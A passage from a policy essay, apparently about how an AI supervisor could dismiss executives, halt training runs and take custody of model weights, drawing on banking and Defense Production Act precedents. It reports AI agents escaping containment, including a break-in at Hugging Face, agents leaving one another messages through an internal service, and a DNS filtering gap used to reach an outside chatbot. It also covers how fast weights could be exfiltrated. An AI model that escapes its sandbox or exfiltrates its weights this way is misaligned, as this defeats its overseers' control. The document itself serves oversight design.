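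Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the foundation holds a special class of stock. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critics' website. If a supervisor ordered the foundation to choose a new company board, most of the foundation's directors would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

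Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so a supervisor could order Alphabet to replace the laboratory's head without changing its own board. An order to replace Alphabet's own leaders would be harder to carry out because the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that directors of such corporations may weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and a stated public mission. This status wouldn't excuse directors from obeying a lawful order, but it could help those who want to comply with one that will cost shareholders money. Directors could also cite the mission at a hearing to argue that the company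 will be less safe without its chief executive.

Securities law can already remove some executives. A court can bar a person who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Settlements can have a similar effect. In 2018 Musk settled a fraud case by paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years, though he stayed on as chief executive. If Anthropic's executives lied to investors about safety, they could face such a case. OpenAI is still private, although *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that it may list in 2027. But these powers apply to fraud, so they would not cover a developer that ran a dangerous test and was honest with its investors.

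### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Even a board with full legal power may be unable to make a dismissal last. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. The board answered to no shareholders, and Fortune (2023) considered this the only reason such a dismissal was possible. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took over for the weekend, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

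On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Murati was the first to sign, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, also signed. The board agreed to Altman's return four days after dismissing him, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

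The episode shows that staff can defeat a dismissal when they have somewhere else to go. Microsoft had money and chips, and promised to hire all of them. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board weakened its position further by giving them almost no explanation for firing him.

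But the board gave in before anyone who signed the letter had to decide whether to leave, so nobody knows how many would have left. Some may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had.

The episode is also weak evidence about removal for a safety failure, because an outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, had caused the dismissal. A supervisor could publish its findings for staff to read, and it wouldn't lose its own job if they objected. It might also bar the dismissed executive from joining another frontier developer. But staff could still leave, and they might resent an official more than they resented their own board. Before dismissing anyone, the supervisor should find out which employees the repairs depend on and ask them privately what would make them stay.

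OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer can lose many senior people without collapsing. 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that its chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and its head of AI ethics all left, while annualised revenue rose from $24 billion to about $40 billion. But the three did not leave together, and none of them ran model training, so their departures are weak evidence of what would happen if a head of research left overnight.

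### Milder forms

A supervisor can reduce executives' power without dismissing them. The draft consent order already does this by giving a supervisor-approved safety officer a veto over launches. The veto works when the chief executive is careless or too optimistic. It works less well against a hostile one, because an officer who depends on other managers for information may not know which launches to refuse.

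The supervisor can instead give a committee of directors a veto. OpenAI needs such a committee's approval to release a new model, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, after warning that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But a veto over releases doesn't cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An order should extend the veto to training and internal use, and require the committee to explain each approval in writing.

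Pay restrictions are another option. Without its regulator's written approval, a significantly undercapitalised bank may not pay a senior executive a bonus or raise an executive's pay above the average for the year before the bank became undercapitalised. The regulator may not give this approval if the bank has failed to submit an acceptable capital plan. A 2023 proposal, set out by Davis Polk (2023), went further. It would let the FDIC recover the responsible executives' bonuses, severance pay and share profits from the previous 24 months if a bank with more than $10 billion in assets fails.

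A freeze on bonuses would barely affect the founders of an AI company. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its public offering, although the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. A ban on selling shares until the developer finished its repairs would affect them more. The supervisor should apply it only to senior executives, because the engineers doing the repairs might leave if they couldn't sell their shares.

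The supervisor can also suspend an executive for a few weeks. Bank agencies can do this as soon as they serve notice of misconduct charges, if they find it necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. A suspension is easier to undo than a dismissal, and it shows whether the company can manage without the person.

### When a new manager would help

Replacing managers makes sense if a competent successor with the same information would have acted differently. Suppose Developer A's head of research learned from an alarm that agents had escaped, but ordered staff to keep the run going. A new head could reverse that decision the same day. Replacing a chief executive who lies to the supervisor or repeatedly denies the safety team the computing it needs could fix the problem just as quickly.

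If the agents escaped through a network connection that nobody knew was open, dismissing senior managers wouldn't fix anything. The head of research may be the person best able to explain how the agents found the connection. A successor would spend the first weeks learning the system, and the dismissal would give the remaining staff a reason to hide their own mistakes. Government takeovers carry a similar risk of losing expertise.

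Job titles can also give a supervisor the wrong idea of who runs a developer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, runs its daily operations while Altman remains chief executive. The supervisor should use emails, approval records and interviews to find out who made the decision at issue, then write the order to cover that person's powers as well as their title.

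Dismissed managers may keep their influence. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, became an adviser in 2026, but 凤凰网科技 reports that two people close to the company said she still spoke to staff almost every day. OpenAI said she was carrying out her advisory duties as planned. This was not improper, but the same arrangement would defeat a removal order. The monitor should check that a removed executive's accounts no longer work and ask staff who gives them instructions.

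The company also needs someone ready to take over. 中国企业家杂志 reports that when Jensen Huang left Nvidia on 12 November 2026, its chief financial officer became interim chief executive. A finance chief can keep a business running but may not be able to judge whether a training run is safe, so developers should name a technical stand-in too.

If the head of research had ignored the alarm, an order might read:

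> Developer A shall immediately suspend its head of research from all decisions about training and deployment. During the suspension, the head of research shall not instruct staff or vote on a successor, but shall answer technical questions in writing, with a copy to the monitor. The technical stand-in shall take over at once. Within seven days, Developer A shall propose an acting head, who may take office only with the supervisor's approval. The supervisor shall hold a hearing within 10 days if the head of research requests one, and must prove that the head of research knew of the alarm and ignored it. The suspension ends after 45 days unless the supervisor has by then issued a written decision to dismiss.

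The head of research's written answers would preserve most of what they know without giving them back any authority. Developer A proposes the replacement because an administration could otherwise use a safety order to install its own allies at a company it disliked. Officials could still reject one candidate after another, so the statute should require them to explain each refusal in writing and let Developer A challenge it in court.

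## Halting training runs

The supervisor needs a separate order to stop Developer A's training run, because suspending the head of research who had refused to stop it would leave it running. Halting one training run is on the second rung of the draft ladder, but an official who writes "stop training" could mean several things.

### What happens when a run stops

During pretraining, tens of thousands of chips work in sync to train one model. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that one late data transfer can leave chips idle, and that a single network failure often used to crash the whole job. Engineers then restarted it from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers therefore have plenty of practice at stopping and restarting runs. If Developer A saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden halt loses at most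 an hour of work. Developer A can resume the run within hours of getting permission if the chips are still free.

A long halt costs more. If the successor trains on 64,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost about $3 million a day, or $138 million over 45 days. Developer A could avoid most of that by giving the chips other work, but it couldn't recover the lost time. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

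A halted training run is easy to restart, so a supervisor can halt one on thin evidence and reverse the decision if it was a mistake. But a developer can also restart the run overnight, so an inspector who confirms a halt has to check again the next day.

### Four different orders

The supervisor can pause one of a developer's training runs, pause all of its large runs, forbid further training of a particular model, or cut off the developer's access to chips.

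| Order | Who carries it out | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | The developer | That the job has ended, no new checkpoints appear, and the logs account for every chip it used |
| Pause all large runs | The developer, with records from its cloud providers | That no job exceeds the size limit at any site |
| Forbid further training of a model | The developer | That every copy in use matches the hash filed on the day of the order |
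| Cut off the chips | The cloud provider or data centre owner | That the developer's accounts are closed or the machines have no power |

An order to pause a single training run is the narrowest kind and the easiest to evade, because the developer can continue much the same work on another model. When OpenAI restricted one model in August 2026, about 85 percent of the computing that model lost shifted to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

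To pause all large runs, the supervisor must define "large", perhaps as any job that uses more than 2,000 chips at once or 10^25 operations in total. Network traffic can help an inspector find violations, since pretraining keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, while answering a customer's question takes only a small group. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because generating the model's attempts at a task looks a lot like serving customers. *The Closing Window* calls for better tools to tell training from ordinary use, and says existing ones must advance beyond prototypes.

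A ban on further training of a model covers small changes as well as large ones. Fine-tuning may use so few chips that nobody notices it in the logs. But the developer gains little from an altered model until the model is used, and then its hash won't match the original. The ban also stops the developer from training the fault out of the model, so the supervisor may need to allow specific repairs.

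Cutting off the chips doesn't require the developer's cooperation. OpenAI trains models on supercomputers at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, and on Microsoft's Fairwater machines, so officials could order Oracle or Microsoft to cut them off. If a developer owns its data centres, officials might have to enter them to do it. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power and leave tamper-proof cameras to watch it. *The Closing Window* treats powering down chips as a last resort between countries that don't trust each other's monitoring, because it also ends the useful work those chips do. At Developer A, powering down the chips could cut off the flagship's customers if the same machines serve them.

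### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most advanced models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. On 20 July it also shut down the container service used for training, which isolates programs from one another, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. After a job resumed, monitoring increased the computing its model needed to produce output by roughly 20 percent.

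The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent training on an information-search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's August procedures had given staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing a job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

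From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment training rather than restart the affected one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also blocked the DNS route at two independent layers.

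OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents the September escape as an example of monitoring that caught a breach of isolation. According to the paper, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the training run and alerts security staff.

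A central OpenAI system called Control Room can now end a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It acts on the infrastructure that produces the output, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. Most of the delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research jobs also stops.

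OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for jobs in which a model produces output, including its attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Stopping those attempts stops the agents from acting and soon leaves them with nothing to learn from. In pretraining, the model mainly reads text and takes no actions, so a supervisor should ask for a separate way to stop pretraining runs.

These pauses show that a frontier developer can halt its most advanced work for 11 days without cutting off its customers. They are weaker evidence about how a government-ordered halt would go, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, its staff wanted the halt to work, and no inspector had to prove that a reluctant company had obeyed. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to decide to stop the job, and under a government order the company might consult its lawyers before deciding.

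A supervisor also cannot count on other companies to pause voluntarily. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's August pause, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies' ad hoc decisions to slow down.

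### The case for acting during training

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, argues that governments must restrain dangerous AI before a developer finishes training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials can find and watch a small number of huge data centres much more easily than every small cluster that could run a finished model.

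Deleting the model afterwards wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that no copy survives. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and produces multiple checkpoints. Someone might also recover weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

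Better algorithms will weaken this argument over time, as they would a compute cap. The paper cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains between 3-fold and 60-fold. Two years from now, matching a model that needs 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate but only 28 at the fast rate, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time. The paper concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well. Efficiency gains affect a 45-day halt less, because even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computing needed would fall by only about a fifth in that time.

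Developers might also spread a run across many small sites, which researchers call distributed training. Data transfer delays already slow runs inside a single data centre, and connections between distant sites are slower, so spreading out a run slows it further. But companies keep publishing ways to reduce this delay. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it. An order to one company can address part of the problem by covering all work on a named model, wherever the chips are.

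The argument is weakest when a model becomes more capable after training, by running for longer or in larger groups. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A thief with a few chips could hardly run that many, but could still ask a stolen model for help with a weapon. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that governments may have to monitor how people run models. It also notes that large groups of agents may need big clusters that officials would already be watching.

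Acting during training is the best chance to prevent a dangerous model from existing. But a developer can still run an unfinished model from a checkpoint, so a halt order should also cover internal use and testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

### Stopping Developer A's successor

Suppose the successor's run takes 100 days and agents escape on day 60. The supervisor doesn't yet know whether the fault lies in the model or in the test environment, so the order should stop the model's activity first and preserve the evidence:

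> Developer A shall stop all training, testing and internal use of Model S within 10 minutes of receiving this order. Within 24 hours, it shall give the inspector the location and hash of every saved copy. It shall keep all logs. It shall not train any copy further, or use any copy's outputs to train another model, without written approval. It may run Model S only for tests the supervisor has approved, on machines with no internet connection. If the inspector cannot confirm the halt within two hours, the supervisor may order the companies that host the chips to disconnect them. This order expires after 45 days.

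If the halt lasts the full 45 days, Developer A finishes the successor on day 145. In the meantime, the ban on using the successor's outputs prevents the company from passing that model's abilities to another, but it doesn't stop the company from using the idle chips for other research.

If investigators find that the agents escaped through a service that other runs share, the supervisor should pause all large runs until engineers secure the service. At OpenAI in July, agents reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software components and used it to leave messages for one another. Pausing only one run would have left that service open to agents in any other run that used it.

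If the successor itself has learned to look for ways to escape, more training may only teach it to hide this better. The supervisor could then forbid further training of the model. Developer A would lose the computing already spent on it, worth about $184 million at $3 million a day. OpenAI accepted a similar kind of loss when it abandoned its September run. Cutting off the chips makes sense only if Developer A refuses to stop training or can't show that it has stopped.

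The 60-percent checkpoint still exists after any of these orders. If it is already dangerous, the supervisor has to secure it as carefully as a finished model.

### Whether a halt just helps rivals

Halting Developer A's training run gives its competitors time to catch up. If they are no safer, the public may gain nothing. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries, because the company that stopped would fall behind.

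This is a good objection to halting one company to slow the whole industry. It is less persuasive when the halt is meant to repair a fault, since a rival without that fault is a safer company to have in the lead. To find out whether rivals share the fault, the supervisor should require them to search their records at once, as Anthropic searched its own after the Hugging Face break-in.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with because a US supervisor can't order them to stop. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Halting every US developer for 45 days would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size. If only Developer A halts, and its American competitors are only a few months behind it, they can keep most of the national lead while it repairs the fault.

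Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would accept that downside. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI very safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. Lifland proposes that the US pause research first, to buy time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Nobody knows whether China would treat such a pause as a reason to negotiate or as a chance to catch up. A supervisor can halt Developer A for a few weeks without settling that question, but would have to address it before ordering the whole industry to stop for months.

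## Taking model weights into government custody

Halting training doesn't stop thieves from taking Developer A's unfinished successor model. If that model is already dangerous and the company can't secure it, the supervisor could take custody of the weights, the top rung of the draft ladder. The closest equivalent in banking is receivership.

### What a bank's receiver gets

Under 12 U.S.C. § 1821(d), the FDIC as receiver acquires all the rights and powers of a failed bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers. It can sell the bank's loans and move its deposits to another bank without their consent, and it can cancel burdensome contracts.

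Closing a bank ends most of the danger because a bank does harm by taking deposits and making loans, which both require legal permission. Its old loans may still go bad, but a thief who copies the loan files can't use them to lose depositors' money. A copy of a model's weights, however, works as well as the original. If a receiver took over Developer A's offices, accounts and data centres but missed one portable drive holding the weights, someone with that drive could still run the model.

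The FDIC can sell a failed bank's assets to a healthy bank. Selling a dangerous model would only move the danger to the buyer, so a government that takes weights has to guard them, destroy them or return them after the model is fixed.

### Four forms of custody

| Form | Who can run the model | Security needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy with a third party | The developer, as before | An offline vault, with the key kept elsewhere | The developer misuses its own copies |
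| Joint control of access | The developer, with the supervisor's approval | Encrypted weights, tamper-resistant key devices and monitored machines | Someone copies the weights while the model is running |
| Storage at a government site | Approved testers at the site | Defences against foreign intelligence services | The developer has kept a copy, or officials misuse theirs |
| Takeover of the company | The company's staff, under government managers | The same defences at every company site | Staff leave, or officials misuse the whole company |

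A business that depends on a supplier's software may ask the supplier to leave a sealed copy of the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. A sealed copy of Developer A's weights would preserve evidence, but it would amount to custody only if the company gave up its other copies.

Joint control relies on splitting the encryption key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a key into five shares so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two are consistent with every possible key. Developer A and the supervisor could hold two shares each, and a court-appointed specialist could hold the fifth. Neither side could then unlock the weights alone,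 and the specialist would decide if they disagreed. A secure device should rebuild the key and erase it after use so that nobody leaves with a copy.

Storing the weights at a government site makes sense when the problem is the developer's own security. OpenAI set a precedent in 2025 when it installed a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes five levels of security and concludes that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest, which should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable governments.

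A full takeover is the hardest to end. The US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008. Officials called the measure temporary, but the government still controlled both companies more than 15 years later.

Joint control is the best first step for Developer A because the engineers who know the successor can keep repairing it, and the supervisor can hand back full control by giving up its shares of the key. If the company has lied about its copies of the weights or let thieves in, the supervisor should move the weights to a government site.

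### Searching for other copies

Every form of custody except the sealed copy fails if the developer keeps another copy of the weights. Nobody can prove that the developer has kept no copy, so inspectors can only make a hidden copy less likely.

The supervisor should first limit outgoing traffic, before the company has time to react. Sending a terabyte of weights out of a data centre takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Engineers can often round the weights from 16 bits each to 4 with little loss of ability, which cuts the transfer time to under four minutes. At a limit of one gigabyte an hour, sending the full weights would take about 42 days and the rounded ones about 10. This limit would suit the successor, which has no customers, but would be too tight for the flagship.

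The developer should then list every copy under oath, including backups, earlier checkpoints and copies at cloud companies. Inspectors can compare the list with storage bills and access logs. Hashes would identify exact copies but not copies with rounded weights, so inspectors would have to load a suspicious file and check whether it behaves like the successor.

Inspectors can watch staff wipe or shred the listed drives, but the supervisor depends on people to disclose any that aren't listed. Rewarding employees who report a hidden copy, and imprisoning executives who lie about one, would probably uncover more than searching the logs again.

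### The Defense Production Act

None of the four bills in Congress provides for custody, so officials would probably turn to the Defense Production Act. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Defense Production Act's three remaining titles. Title I lets the President make companies accept and prioritise government contracts, Title III pays for new production, and Title VII includes various general powers.

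President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on one of those general powers, the power to gather information. That power is also the best legal basis for demanding a list of copies, but it doesn't let officials take any of them.

Title I is more forceful. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes Title I's routine use, which puts the government first in line for an existing product, from two broader powers. The President can require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the President thinks necessary for national defence. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

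The act limits control over the civilian market to materials that are "scarce and critical". An official could argue that moving all of Developer A's weights to a government vault is a form of allocation, but a file that anyone can copy in minutes is not scarce in the ordinary sense. The government might do better to order a copy under a compulsory contract. But the regulations by default let a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied", and Developer A sells access to its models, not their weights. The Commerce Department can override that default, though a court might ask whether Congress meant to allow it.

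The act may soon lapse. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding bill, would move the date to 11 December. The stopgap became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The final law seems to have kept the extension, because the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced new spending under the act on 8 October. Congress has days left to renew it. According to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), the most likely outcome is another stopgap, perhaps until February or March, which would also have to extend the act.

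A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit responds to a wider complaint that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) makes this complaint from a free-market position. The limit would be a modest obstacle to a custody order, since the President decides when to declare a national emergency.

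### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952 President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman couldn't do this without authority from Congress. At the time, the Defense Production Act had a title on requisitioning property, but Truman had not followed its procedures. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A lawyer who argues that Title I authorizes seizure today has to explain why Congress once thought a separate title was needed.

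Justice Robert Jackson's influential concurrence in *Youngstown* added that a President's power is weakest when it conflicts with what Congress has decided. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders under the Act the only federal response to an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed that version, a President who seized weights on other grounds would be acting where presidential power is weakest.

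Two other laws are of limited help. A section of the military draft law, 50 U.S.C. § 3816, lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it to help the government obtain products, so it is poorly suited to locking them away. Emergency sanctions law lets the President freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but freezing doesn't transfer ownership. The law allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

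### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets, and it probably covers model weights too.

Owners of failed banks have usually lost claims for compensation after a government takeover. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court reasoned that a thrift's owners had entered a business in which they knew the government could take over a failing firm. A licensing law that announced the custody power in advance would give an AI supervisor a similar argument. But a developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court made the government pay for raisins it had demanded from growers and rejected the argument that it could require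 them to give up part of the crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest.

Suppose the government takes the only copies of Developer A's successor model after the company has finished it. One measure of the model's value is the cost of computing for its 100-day run, about $307 million. A buyer would look at future profits. If the model would earn $500 million in its first month and its monthly profit would halve every six months as better models appeared, it would earn about $4.6 billion in total. Courts normally award what a willing buyer would have paid, so the $4.6 billion figure is closer to the legal test.

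The government would answer that nobody would pay $4.6 billion for a model too dangerous to sell. Developer A would reply that officials can't ban a model to lower its price and then take it at that price. Courts generally ignore a fall in value that the taking itself caused. The outcome might depend on whether the danger was real. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the Army owed nothing for oil depots it had destroyed in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. A government that destroyed a dangerous model could rely on that case much more easily than one that kept the model and used it.

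Under joint control the company would keep its weights and lose only time, so the bill should be smaller.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has already threatened to use Title I on a frontier developer, though to widen the permitted uses of its model rather than restrict them. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to accept that term by the 27th and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if he didn't.

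Rozenshtein writes that the government could have been demanding one of two things. The first is the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The Pentagon could call that the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could call it a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government here. The second is a Claude retrained to remove its refusals. That looks much more like a new product, and demanding it might also force the company to express views it rejects, which would raise free-speech questions.

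A government that held the weights could avoid the second argument by doing the retraining itself, since removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than training the model. Custody would therefore give officials more than Hegseth had threatened to demand.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth did not carry out the threat but named the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the later court opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was hard to call a company a supply chain risk while also calling its product so essential that the government must compel access to it.

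The courts have split over the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2 to 1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

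Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

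These rulings concern the government's power to stop buying a product, which is much broader than its power to seize one. But Lin's decision points to a risk for custody orders. If officials seized a developer's weights soon after a contract dispute, the developer would argue that safety was a pretext, and a judge might agree.

### Whether seized models keep their value

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that coercion would destroy what the government wanted. In the essay's hypothetical scenario, the government first gets a copy of an existing model. The model falls behind the frontier within a quarter, and within a year it may be worse than what hobbyists can run at home. The government then compels the company to retrain a newer model. Staff work more slowly and write more memos to protect themselves,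 and three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors become wary, the government has to guarantee the company's debts, and it ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

The scenario is a thought experiment that assumes each setback leads to the next. The part about staff is plausible, given how OpenAI's employees reacted to Sam Altman's dismissal. Many senior researchers are also rich enough to leave whenever they like.

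This is a strong argument against seizing a company in order to lead the world in AI. It is weaker when the purpose is to contain a dangerous model, because a supervisor doesn't need that model to stay at the frontier. The supervisor does need people who can repair the model, which is another reason to prefer joint control to a takeover. The case for custody should also weaken over time, because a model that hobbyists can match within a year may not be worth guarding for much longer than that.

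### Theft and abuse

Governments lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them to build WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017.

A government copy held alongside the developer's gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. Storing several companies' models at one site concentrates the risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 23 percent. If one government site holds all five models instead and also has a 5 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of any theft falls to 5 percent, but a thief would get all five. The average number of stolen models is the same. Since foreign spies would try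 harder to break into a site with five models, the government would need much better security than the companies to keep that average from rising.

Abuse by the custodian is the more serious objection. Officials with a capable model and no outside checks could use it to watch opponents, break into their computers or replace staff who might refuse an unlawful order. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging frontier developers into a single government-led project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought the merger could either improve or worsen security. Custody of one company's model is a much smaller step, but a supervisor that took weights from one developer after another would end up with something similar to a merged project, without a vote to create one.

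*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, proposes safeguards that would also suit a centralised project. Officials would use only models trained to follow the law, and auditors would check those models for secret loyalties to a person or group. Several bodies would have access to advanced systems, so that no small group could use them against everyone else. These safeguards depend on honest auditors. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain a law-abiding model, so control of the keys matters more than the model's good behaviour.

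Congress faced a similar problem after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. Presidents then transferred them to the military in stages, and by the early 1960s the military held most of them. An AI statute should require a new act of Congress for any transfer of model weights from civilian to military custody.

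### A custody order for Developer A

If thieves had entered Developer A's network and the company could not remove them, an order under such a statute might read:

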